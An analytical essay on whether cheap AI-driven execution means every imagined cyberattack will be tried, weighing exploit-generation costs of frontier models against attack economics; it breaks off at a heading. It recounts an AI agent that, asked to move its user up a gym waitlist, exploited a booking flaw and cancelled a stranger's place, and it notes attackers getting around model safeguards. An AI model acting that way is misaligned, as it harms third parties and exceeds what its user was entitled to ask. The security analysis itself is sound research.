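# Does cheap execution mean every imagined cyberattack gets tried, and should software be tested against frontier AI before purchase?

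## What is a cyberattack made of, and what does the claim say?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or steal from a computer system against its owner's wishes. Until recently, a good one took skilled people a lot of time. AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) now do much of that work at a small fraction of the cost. The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

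Some people conclude that any attack someone can imagine will now be tried. That conclusion leads easily to a proposal that regulators or large buyers should require software to face an AI-assisted attack before anyone buys it. Such testing might be worthwhile even if attackers try far fewer attacks than the conclusion supposes, and it might do little good even if they try everything.

### From a flaw to a ransom

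In March 2026 an American court sentenced Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, to 81 months in prison. The US Department of Justice describes him as an "initial access broker", a person who breaks into company networks and sells access to other criminals. His trade is an ordinary one, so it is a good example for showing the parts of an attack.

Volkov began by looking for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. When the software's maker learns of a flaw, it normally issues a patch, a correction that customers must install. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about, or has not yet fixed, is a zero-day. Attackers can do a great deal without zero-days. Once a patch is out, the UK's National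 Cyber Security Centre explains in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an attacker only has to find systems whose owners have not updated. There are many such systems, since organisations take an average of 243 days to patch, according to Jason Healey (2026) in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*.

After finding a way into a business network, Volkov sold the access for up to $1,000 plus a percentage of the profits, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. His customers then ran ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files, and demanded payment in cryptocurrency to unlock them. Two of at least eight confirmed victims paid a total of about $1.5 million, which the conspirators divided. Volkov also pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian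 Initial Access Broker Handed 81-Month Sentence*. Laundering is as much a part of the attack as the break-in. Turning access to a system into money the attacker can keep is called monetisation, and it is a separate job from breaking in.

A ransomware gang paid at most $1,000 up front for a way into a company's network, and two ransoms brought in $1.5 million. Volkov's percentage narrows that gap, but getting in was hardly the expensive part even before AI agents could help.

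Another prosecution, of a Ukrainian named Stryzhak who used ransomware called Nefilim, shows more clearly how gangs pick their victims. Nefilim's administrators let him use their code in exchange for 20 percent of his ransoms, the US Department of Justice says, and the gang typically prepared a separate version of the program and a separate ransom note for each victim. The administrators preferred companies in the United States, Canada or Australia with annual revenue above $100 million, and in July 2021 one of them urged Stryzhak to target companies above $200 million. He and others did part of their choosing after breaking into a company's network, when they looked up what the company was worth, the department says. This suggests the gang was rationing its work on extortion at least as much as its work on breaking in, though one case can't establish that for gangs in general.

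Attacks that start with deception have a similar chain. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* breaks down a simple case of phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. Someone has to identify targets, write the emails, steal the passwords, log in with them, use the access to make money and launder the proceeds. The rate-limiting step is the one that determines how many attacks a group can complete. If AI speeds up some other step, the group may complete hardly any more attacks than before.

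### Who attacks, and what they want

Attackers want different things, and a fall in cost matters more to some than to others. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) first distinguish breadth from depth. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents.) An attacker could go after millions of people cheaply or one rich target with great care, but almost never both.

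Mass criminals chose to attack many people, and they don't care who the victims are. They send the same phishing message to everyone, or try leaked passwords on site after site until one works.

Ransomware groups fall somewhere in between. Healey classes them with the smash-and-grab attackers, who move fast across many networks and use very little deception, but Nefilim's revenue threshold shows that such a group can also be selective about its victims.

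State espionage services want particular information from well-defended targets, and they may stay hidden in a network for months or years to get it. They also account for much of the most serious activity. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the head of the NCSC attributes three quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states. Money does not limit these services, so Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis, expecting the models of 2025 to add little to what well-funded services could already do.

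Some attackers want attention, revenge, or to make a point. In 1996 hackers defaced the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". A few years later a teenager known as "mafiaboy" launched a denial-of-service attack on Amazon, eBay and Yahoo! to make their sites unavailable, and the White House held its first cybersecurity summit in response. Healey remarks that amateurs seeking bragging rights were behind many early incidents, when there was no easy way to make money from a break-in. These attackers don't have to negotiate a ransom or launder money. Apart from the risk of arrest, they have little to deal with beyond the attack itself, so cheap execution should in principle change the most for them.

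### The claim as an argument

Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People have imagined many attacks that nobody has tried.
2. What stops them is execution cost: the money, time and skill it takes to carry out an attack already thought of.
3. AI brings execution cost close to zero.
4. So someone will try those attacks.

"Try" here means launching the attack at a real target, whether or not it succeeds. Golden Gate Institute calls it "unrealistic" to assume that automating part of an attack obviously brings many more successful attacks. That warning is fair, but it is about successes, and the claim would still be true if attackers made many more attempts and most of them failed.

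There is decent support for the idea that some attacks go untried, partly because of the effort they take. Carlini and colleagues observe that criminals who take over a home computer nearly always do something generic, such as encrypting every file, even when the messages or photographs on it might be worth far more as blackmail. They attribute this to the limited effort criminals can spend on each machine, and write that it "is not due to lack of imagination on part of the attacker". David Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* describes devices such as internet-connected alarm clocks and toy drones as "secure by apathy", meaning that they are easy to break into but nobody bothers. Thomas and Erin Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) makes the same point about software, crediting part of the world's safety to "a scarcity of elite attention". The best exploit developers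 worked on web browsers, which were valuable and prestigious targets, and ignored the unglamorous systems in regional banks and hospitals.

Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron write in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that AI can turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities". Published prices also suggest that AI lowers the cost of carrying out an attack.

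The conclusion follows from this only if execution cost is the sole barrier to an attack. An attack that is free to carry out can still go untried if the criminal fears prison or has no way to collect the money, or if few people want what it would achieve. None of the writers above says that cost is the only barrier. Carlini and colleagues state explicitly that they are modelling a capable criminal group that wants to maximise profit, which is a much narrower group than everyone with an idea for an attack.

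### Ability without skill

Schneier has since given another reason for a similar worry, one that doesn't depend on price alone. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, he distinguishes skill, knowing how to do something, from ability, being in a position to get it done. For most of history the two went together. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier says this was partly bravado, but whatever they could do, they had learned how to do. "Script kiddies", by contrast, understood very little of what they were doing and ran attack tools written by other people. The number of potential attackers grew as these tools spread, and AI extends this to people who need to do little more than ask.

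Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Schneier attributes this to the long process of acquiring such skills, which also instils "a moral and ethical code". Someone who gets the ability without the training doesn't acquire that code, and often stands outside any professional community that could enforce one.

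If he is right, the need for skill both made attacks expensive and limited who could carry them out, so an AI that removes that need removes both obstacles. He does not expect AI companies' safeguards to restore that limit for long, because people can run open models on their own machines without safeguards. He also doesn't think developers can make models that are unable to attack, since finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.

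The analogy is imperfect. Medical training also gives a person a career to lose and screens out people who can't plan years ahead, so self-interest may explain the restraint that the analogy attributes to ethics. And many skilled hackers, including Volkov, had no professional code at all. Still, the argument supports the prediction that there will be more potential attackers and that they will be less restrained on average. It gives no particular reason to think that they will try every attack anyone has thought of.

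### Weak, middle and strong

People who say that AI will bring more attacks may mean quite different things, and it helps to separate three.

The weak version, which is also the official view, is that there will be more attempts, mostly of familiar kinds. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". The NCSC had gone further in May 2025, when it expected AI to raise the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". That forecast would count against any stronger version, but it is now dated. In the same document the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027.

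Even the weak version of the claim, that there will be more attacks of familiar kinds, could still mean serious harm. Healey expects something like a return to the early 2000s, when worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) swept through common software every few months. In January 2003, the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week because of one.

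On the middle version of the claim, many *new kinds* of attack are attempted because they become profitable. Carlini and colleagues state this version best. They expect LLMs to open up approaches that were "not economically viable so far", such as setting a ransom according to what is on each victim's computer, or attacking programs that have only a few thousand users. In May 2025 they also conceded that some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely. Manheim's view fits this version too, since he expects automated attacks on things that used to be safe because nobody cared to attack them. The Ptaceks' view also fits. They predict that successful exploit developers will stop choosing targets and "just aim at everything", which is close to the strong version. But their "everything" refers to targets (operating systems, routers, printers, a dishwasher), and an attacker could aim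 at all of them with the same few ideas.

The strong version of the claim is that every attack someone can imagine will be tried. None of these writers states it outright. The closest wording is in *This is going to hurt. Part 4*, an August 2026 blog post by the Dutch company Conduction, written with AI assistance. According to the post, every "nobody would ever try that" assumption in an organisation's software "is now going to be tried, at scale". The post opens with an Australian who asked his AI agent to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's place. This example fits the claim badly, because nobody had imagined the attack before the agent came across it while carrying out the man's request.

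Sharon Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, also comes close to the claim when she writes that "every weakness becomes worth a try." This is her wording, not that of the security researchers whose cost study she was reporting, and she adds that their agents did worse and cost twice as much in more realistic conditions. "Worth a try" also describes the payoff of an attack, and many things worth trying are never tried.

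Both sentences are about flaws in software. An imagined attack also includes a purpose, and somebody has to want the result enough to act. This makes the strong version easy to challenge. Nobody could list every attack people have imagined and check whether each has been tried, but a single attack that is cheap, widely known and still almost never tried would be enough to refute it.

Headlines are a poor guide to which version is coming true. MalwareTech complains in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that every attack involving AI makes the news while ordinary phishing, which happens constantly, does not. The trade press spent weeks on PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", before it emerged that the program was a New York university's research project and that no criminal had ever used it. Manheim counts the first AI-powered ransomware among his signs that attacks are growing more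 sophisticated. He doesn't name the program, but if he means PromptLock, it is very weak evidence.

### The proposal

Regulators or large buyers would require a software product to go through an AI attack test before anyone buys it. This is an authorised test in which a frontier model or AI agent looks for exploitable flaws. The seller would then have to fix any flaws it finds, or at least disclose them to the buyer.

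An article in Just Security calls for regulators to have the power to test an AI model before its developer releases it, and to keep it off the market if the risks are unacceptable. The concern there is what people might do with the model. This differs from an AI attack test, which uses a model to test other software. That software might be a payroll program or a hospital's booking system with no AI in it. A government could adopt either policy without the other.

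## How cheap has carrying out an attack become?

The third step of the argument is that AI brings the cost of execution close to zero. Researchers and AI companies have published many prices, and most look tiny. Nearly all of them cover only tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that AI companies charge for. An attacker has other expenses, and some of the best-known figures leave out some of the tokens too.

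### Fifty dollars for an exploit

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* described an experiment in which agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote exploits for a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Across six versions of the problem, with different goals and defences, the agents produced more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour, and a full-length run of Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest version took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50.

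Heelan adds that he was running four agents in parallel on that problem, so the true cost was closer to $150. That excludes the cost of finding the flaw, which another of his agents had found earlier, and the time he spent building the agents and the automatic check for whether an exploit worked. He doesn't say what a person would charge for the same job. QuickJS is also at least ten times smaller and simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome or Firefox. But as he made the problems harder, spending more tokens kept producing solutions, and his budget ran out before he found the models' limit. He thinks we should start assuming that a group's ability to break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs.

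### Where the $100,000 comes from

The most quoted comparison with human cost comes from Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular, a lab that tests models for AI developers. Goldman reported that they found model costs of under $50 for tasks that would cost close to $100,000 if people did them.

In Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, three models from 2025 attacked ten practice websites that imitated real break-ins, and they solved nine. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10, including failed runs. That comes to less than $36, so "under $50" seems to be the price of the whole set. The study gives no figure for human labour, only bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. The eight bounties listed add up to $92,300, or $80,300 without the challenge that no model solved.

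If the $100,000 comes from bounties, it isn't a labour cost. A bounty mostly reflects what the flaw is worth to the company, and the person who collects it may have worked for a month or an afternoon. An experienced penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses) solved the challenges before the models tried them, but Wiz doesn't give the tester's hours. Wiz does give a person's time in a separate case, where an agent spent about an hour looking for the weak point behind a real security incident and found nothing. A human investigator who had watched it fail then started afresh and found the problem in about five minutes, which would cost little at almost any wage.

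RAND, an American research organisation, provides a better comparison because it gave people and agents the same tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that people given eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 found the harder challenges very difficult, even if they had technical backgrounds. In 2026 the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. This is a much bigger change for novices than cheaper expert labour would be, because a year earlier they mostly couldn't do these tasks at all.

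### Winning runs and losing runs

Anthropic published its own costs in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but the team made a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. They write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

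They also give costs for turning known flaws in Linux into exploits. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, and a harder one took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They say a skilled researcher has historically needed days to weeks for such work. The team picked these two successes from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded, so an average cost that included the failures might be higher.

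Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes calculating the expected cost of a success by dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successes. Successful runs are unusually cheap because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run can continue until it hits its limit. On one of Irregular's challenges, the average successful run cost $2.87, but the expected cost of a success was $224.

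The same calculation gives a different result for ExploitBench, a test that uses real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave agents 41 flaws that Google had already patched, along with the patches. They again use a bounty as the human price, the $10,000 Google pays to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. According to the blog post *ExploitBench – Real exploitation is a ladder* (2026), the cheapest fully successful run cost $14 with GPT-5.5, while Mythos Preview typically cost about $220.

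Those figures are again for successful runs. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, GPT-5.5 fully exploited two flaws in 123 runs, which cost roughly $3,075 in total. Developments Today's *Benchmarking a more dangerous capability frontier* repeats The Decoder's figure of $36,428 for Mythos Preview's 122 runs. Lee and Brumley credit that model with exploiting 18 flaws under their main test conditions.

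| Task and model | Price of a winning run | All runs divided by successes |
|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography, unnamed model (Irregular) | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network, unnamed model (Irregular) | $7.15 | $965 |
| V8 flaws, GPT-5.5 (*ExploitBench – Real exploitation is a ladder*; The Decoder) | $14 at the cheapest | about $1,500 per flaw |
| V8 flaws, Mythos Preview (*ExploitBench – Real exploitation is a ladder*; Developments Today) | about $220 | about $2,000 per flaw |
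| 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, Mythos Preview (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues) | under $50 | under $20,000 |

The figures in the right-hand column are too high for some purposes, because the OpenBSD search also produced several dozen other findings and an attacker who needs only one exploit would stop after the first success. Still, Mythos Preview looks about sixteen times as expensive as GPT-5.5 if we compare only successful runs, but only about a third more expensive if we count all runs.

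Irregular doesn't conclude from this that attacks are expensive. A success rate of 1.7 percent sounds harmless, but plenty of criminals can afford $224.

### Newer models and open ones

The evidence is mixed on whether these prices fall with each new model. ExploitGym is a larger test, in which agents get a known flaw and must write an exploit for it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the testers switch off some security defences in its standard setting. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected the published costs in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*. GPT-5.5 cost $35.43 per task and solved 129 of 869, or about $240 per solved task. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about $147 per task and solved 293, or about $435 per solved task, presumably because it spends longer on problems and solves harder ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against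 Offensive Security Benchmarks* found its cost per success similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

The price of a fixed level of ability seems to have dropped quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. *MobileCybench* (2026) puts the price of Sol's output tokens at $30 per million, while Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* puts Mythos Preview's at $125. Together, these figures imply that the output cost of similar performance fell to about a twelfth within months. The best available attack may therefore stay expensive while attacks that recently required the best model become cheap.

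Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheaper still. Wang and colleagues built a system for two Chinese models that cost $4.80 per task with GLM-5.2 and $20.91 with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 solved 79 of the 225 ExploitGym tasks attempted, and GLM-5.3 solved 157 of 485. These success rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because security experts on the team chose which tasks to attempt. If we count every skipped task as a failure, as the team does in its own comparison, each success cost about $53 with GLM-5.2 and $116 with GLM-5.3. The skipped tasks might have cost more per attempt than these figures assume, but GPT-5.5's cost per success is more than twice the higher figure.

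### What the token bill leaves out

Criminals can't always buy at the published price. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards on OpenAI's public version, and Anthropic (2026) offers its Mythos models through a programme with tiers of access. Wang and colleagues cite refusals by frontier models as one reason they used open-weight models. A criminal would also have to use open-weight models or get around the safeguards, and none of these studies includes the cost of getting around them. The open-weight figures are therefore probably the relevant ones for many attackers.

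But the open-weight figures depend heavily on expert set-up. When Wang and colleagues removed the security knowledge they had built into their system, it solved 24 of 40 test cases instead of 30, and the cost rose by 85 percent. With an ordinary programming agent around it, GLM-5.2 solved only 39 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks. Wiz also excludes the cost of developing an agent, fitting it to a target and paying any human involved. Someone has to pay for set-up only once, though, so the cost per target is high for a person with one target and very low for a group with thousands. People who get a finished system from someone else could avoid almost all of that cost.

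Somebody also has to check the results. ARTEMIS, an agent from Stanford, searched a real university network at a running cost of $18 an hour, according to Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025). Euronews (2025) reports that it beat nine of ten human testers and that 82 percent of its reports were valid, which leaves nearly one in five for a person to throw out. Before sending Mythos Preview's findings to software makers, Anthropic paid professional contractors to check them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, counts tokens and paid data lookups but excludes analysts' review time, storage and some of the computing infrastructure.

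I would expect checking to cost an attacker less than it costs a defender.

An attacker with a copy of the software can test an exploit by running it, as Heelan's agents did, and doesn't have to write a report that convinces a busy maintainer. Trying an unproven exploit on a live target is riskier because a failed attempt may alert the owner.

Most of these tests had no system owner who might notice the attack. RAND's challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need them. Their absence affects the cost estimates as well as the realism of the tests, because dividing total spending by successes assumes that an attacker can fail fifty times and lose only the money spent on tokens. Irregular accepts that this assumption fits criminals who attack many targets much better than it fits a spy with one well-defended target, for whom a single failure may close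 off the way in.

### Which steps have a price

The published figures cover the steps of an attack very unevenly:

- Finding flaws has plenty of prices. Besides Anthropic's searches, *MobileCybench* reports 500 agent runs on mobile apps at a total of $6,973, with a median of $10.95.
- Writing exploits has the most, from Heelan, Anthropic, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In most of these tests the agent started with a flaw that someone else had found.
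- Breaking in and moving through a network has prices mainly for practice systems. Heelan warns that his results say less about this work, since an agent can't rehearse all of it offline and one wrong action can end the operation.
- Staying hidden has success rates but no separate price. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 56 percent on Irregular's evasion tasks, against 98 percent on its simulated network attacks.
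- Choosing a victim who can pay, negotiating a ransom and laundering the money have no price in any of these studies.

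## Why were most possible attacks never tried?

The best-known explanation of why most possible attacks never happen centers on choosing a victim and collecting the money, which have no published price. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, developed it in a series of papers in the early 2010s. About two billion people used the internet at the time. Most of them ignored most security precautions, and most escaped regular harm.

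This is hard to reconcile with an assumption that Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, found in textbooks and expert advice, that an attacker will use any means available and so a defender has to block all of them. That makes sense for one person with one determined enemy, but it can't be true of everyone. Even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers at the time, would each have had a thousand users to deal with. An attacker can reach a thousand people with one email, though, so the number of attackers matters less than how much each attack costs and how much it brings in.

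### An attack has to pay

Herley's condition for an attack made for money is

E{G} − C > 0

G is the gain from an attack, and E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including those that fail. C is the cost of an attack, including finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Suppose a criminal spends $20 on each attempt and one attempt in a hundred brings in $1,000. The successful attempt makes a profit of $980, but the average gain is only $10, so the criminal loses an average of $10 per attempt. Quoting only the price of an AI agent's successful run likewise leaves out the money spent on failed runs.

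Many attacks that sound clever fail this test. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. An attacker who knows the name may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

Herley grants that if C were zero, the condition would rule nothing out. Attackers would hit every target continuously and use up every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared. But he argues that C is never zero and calls it "the principal brake on attacker effort".

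Part of his evidence is that spam, which is about as cheap as an attack can be, doesn't overwhelm all other internet traffic, as it would if it were free. He also notes that someone has to set up an automatic attack and pay for the infrastructure, and that a program that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow. Even when a program gets into accounts for almost nothing, getting money out of them is usually difficult.

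The spam argument is the weakest of these. Herley's earlier paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), treated spam as a case where the cost is roughly zero, and nearly everyone with an email address gets spam. Spam is therefore also decent evidence that attackers will try a nearly free attack on everybody. His other arguments matter more for the claim that every imagined attack will be tried, because they concern costs that remain after execution becomes cheap.

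### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Some attacks cost very little per victim. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the total cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

Here N is the number of targets, and the sign in the middle means "is much less than". Phishing and worms are scalable. The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to the number of targets.

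Internet users see scalable attacks every day, but Herley thinks they are a minority of the possible kinds. Any attack that needs human effort for each victim is non-scalable. Examples include reading a password over someone's shoulder, researching where a person went to school to answer a security question, and writing a convincing message to one employee. Scalable attacks have their own drawback, which is that an attacker who reaches millions of people is easy to notice, and this alerts defenders and attracts competitors.

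An attacker pays to develop an exploit only once, so attackers have more to gain from targeting software with many users. Carlini and colleagues compare a program that has 10,000 users with one that has 10 million. An exploit for the smaller program is probably much cheaper to develop, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals mostly left such programs alone, even though they were often easier to attack than popular ones.

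### Finding the one in ten thousand

A non-scalable attack is profitable only if the attacker can find the right people. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would succeed and bring in more money than it costs. When 1 percent of people are viable, attacking everyone is profitable only if the net gain from a viable target is more than 99 times the cost of an attack. Otherwise the attacker has to choose whom to attack without being able to see directly who is viable.

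Suppose that 1 target in 10,000 is viable and that 1 attack in 20 must pay. An attacker who picks at random will succeed once in 10,000 attempts, so he has to do 500 times better than chance. He needs some observable sign, such as an address or an occupation, that satisfies

P(sign | viable) ≥ (T/d) · P(sign | not viable)

The left side is the probability that a viable target shows the sign, and the last term is the probability that any other target does. T is the fraction of attacks that must pay, 1/20, and d is the fraction of targets that are viable, 1/10,000. T/d is 500, so the sign must be 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

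In a population of a million, 100 people would be viable targets. If half of them show the sign, the attacker can find 50, and he can tolerate 950 failures alongside them. So fewer than one in a thousand of the other 999,900 people may show the sign. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it. Doctors reached that accuracy with decades of work and millions of examples. A criminal mostly has his own past victims to learn from, and he can't find many victims until he has learned to recognise them.

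The rarer viable targets are, the less an attacker can rely on signs that a target is viable. Herley says that signs which give a 90 percent chance of success when 1 target in 100 is viable give only a 0.09 percent chance when 1 in 100,000 is. That figure is too low, because he uses an approximation that breaks down at probabilities as high as 90 percent, and the full version of Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9 percent. His point still holds, since the chance of success falls from 90 percent to less than 1 percent.

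Herley argues that an attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay, even if one success might cover thousands of failures, because criminals have budgets. Someone who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has about a 60 percent chance of spending $10,000 before finding a victim. By then he can't tell whether he has been unlucky or the idea is bad.

This explains the odd emails that gave the paper its title. Of the scam emails Herley examined, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria, a country many people already associated with scams. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes up hours of the scammer's time. An absurd story puts off everyone except the people most likely to send money, so the scammer wastes less time on the others.

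Herley also shows that everybody can be vulnerable while almost nobody gets attacked. In his example, there are 10,000 kinds of attack, each of which works on a different 1 in 10,000 people. A success earns 20 times the cost of an attempt, and an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person can tell which is viable 90 percent of the time. The most profitable strategy reaches fewer than 1 percent of people. Herley chose these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, so we can't tell from them how many attacks the difficulty of finding viable targets has prevented. Neither paper measures what fraction of targets is viable for any real attack.

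Attackers can also look for a population in which good targets are easier to recognise. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that effort on individual targets is profitable only when value is visible and concentrated in a few of them. Company revenue meets both conditions, which probably helps explain why the Nefilim gang chose its victims by revenue. Large revenue is a much better sign of a good target than a home address, though it doesn't guarantee that the gang can get in or that the company will pay.

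### Stolen passwords and scarce mules

Bank passwords are the best example of access that is hard to turn into money. US rules limit a consumer's loss from electronic fraud to $50, and many banks refund the whole amount. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, infer that banks can afford to promise refunds only because they can usually reverse the transfers. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, dishonest customers could send money to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund.

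Business cases suggest that banks can often block or reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves took $2 million from Global Title Services, and $1.8 million of it came back. When thieves took $110,000 from a Massachusetts charity, its bank blocked or reversed all of it.

To get round this, thieves use money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Many think they have found a work-from-home job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief transfers $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The bank then discovers the fraud, returns $9,000 to the victim and takes it back from the mule. In effect, the thief has stolen $8,100 from the mule and used the victim's password only to make the job look real.

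Most mules make one transfer before their accounts become useless. Torpig, a single network of infected computers, collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days. At that rate, its owners would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use them all. Florêncio and Herley quote an estimate from Cisco, a network equipment maker, that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. The difficulty of recruiting mules and getting past the banks' fraud detection therefore probably limited how much money was stolen, and stealing more passwords would hardly have increased it.

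Prices on criminal forums fit this account. One seller offered credentials with a face value of $10 million for $500, which would make little sense if the accounts were easy to empty. But these are asking prices on forums full of cheats, and Florêncio and Herley say nobody had published evidence of a completed sale, so the shortage of mules is better evidence. Florêncio and Herley's argument covers only American consumers. Small businesses didn't have the same protection and had more money to lose, and criminals frequently targeted them.

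The shortage of mules limited how much money thieves got, but they still stole far more passwords than they could use, because each extra one took almost no extra effort. So an obstacle late in an attack may prevent most of the harm without preventing most of the attempts, at least when the early steps are scalable. This makes the mule shortage a weak rebuttal to the claim that everything will be tried.

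Such obstacles can also disappear. Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, as "another possible strategy" that works best on people without good backups. A victim who pays a ransom in cryptocurrency sends the money deliberately, and no bank can reverse the payment. The criminal still has to launder the money, but he no longer needs a mule between him and the victim's bank.

### Why bother with a new exploit?

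Attackers skip attacks that would lose money, and they also skip many profitable ones because another attack is easier. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable path to what they want. Someone who wants to tamper with widely used software could look for a zero-day in the servers that distribute it, but buying a stolen password, phishing a maintainer or recruiting an insider may be cheaper. In the breaches studied for telecoms company Verizon's 2025 report, attackers got in through a vulnerability 20 percent of the time and through misused credentials 22 percent of the time.

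The same reasoning applies to the choice between exploits. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, dispute the assumption behind much official advice on which flaws to fix, that attackers will eventually use every weakness they can. They cite earlier findings that only about 100 of 50,000 recorded vulnerabilities (0.2 percent) posed a real risk from web attackers. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, cites a much higher estimate of about 15 percent, but even that leaves most vulnerabilities unused.

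Their explanation is that a new exploit has a large fixed cost, while an old one costs almost nothing to keep using. A RAND study found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, according to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026). Once an attacker has an exploit, the number of machines it can reach falls as owners install patches. Allodi and colleagues write the number still vulnerable after time t as

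N · θ · e^(−λt)

N is the total number of machines, θ is the fraction with the vulnerability, and λ is the rate at which owners fix it. If 200,000 of a million machines have the flaw and owners fix 90 percent of those still vulnerable every six months, 20,000 are vulnerable after six months and 2,000 after a year.

The attacker has to decide when to pay for a new exploit. In the model, he waits as long as

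C/(r·N) > δ/(λ + δ) · (θ_new − θ_old)

C now means the cost of the new exploit alone, r is the revenue from each machine, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. θ_old is the fraction of machines that his existing exploits cover, and θ_new is the fraction he would cover after adding the new one. The left side compares the cost of the exploit with what the whole population of machines could earn him. The right side depends on how many more machines the new exploit would let him cover.

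Allodi and colleagues derive three main predictions:

1. Mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program. A second flaw in the same version adds no new machines, so the right side is zero and any appreciable cost is a reason to wait.
2. They will prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit reliably, because those have a lower fixed cost.
3. They will be slow to adopt new exploits. With ordinary assumptions about how much people discount future money, the wait should be at least 100 days.

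The model also has a limiting case much like Herley's. If the cost of a new exploit falls to zero relative to the revenue, an attacker might again use any weakness at any time.

### Two million pairs of attacks

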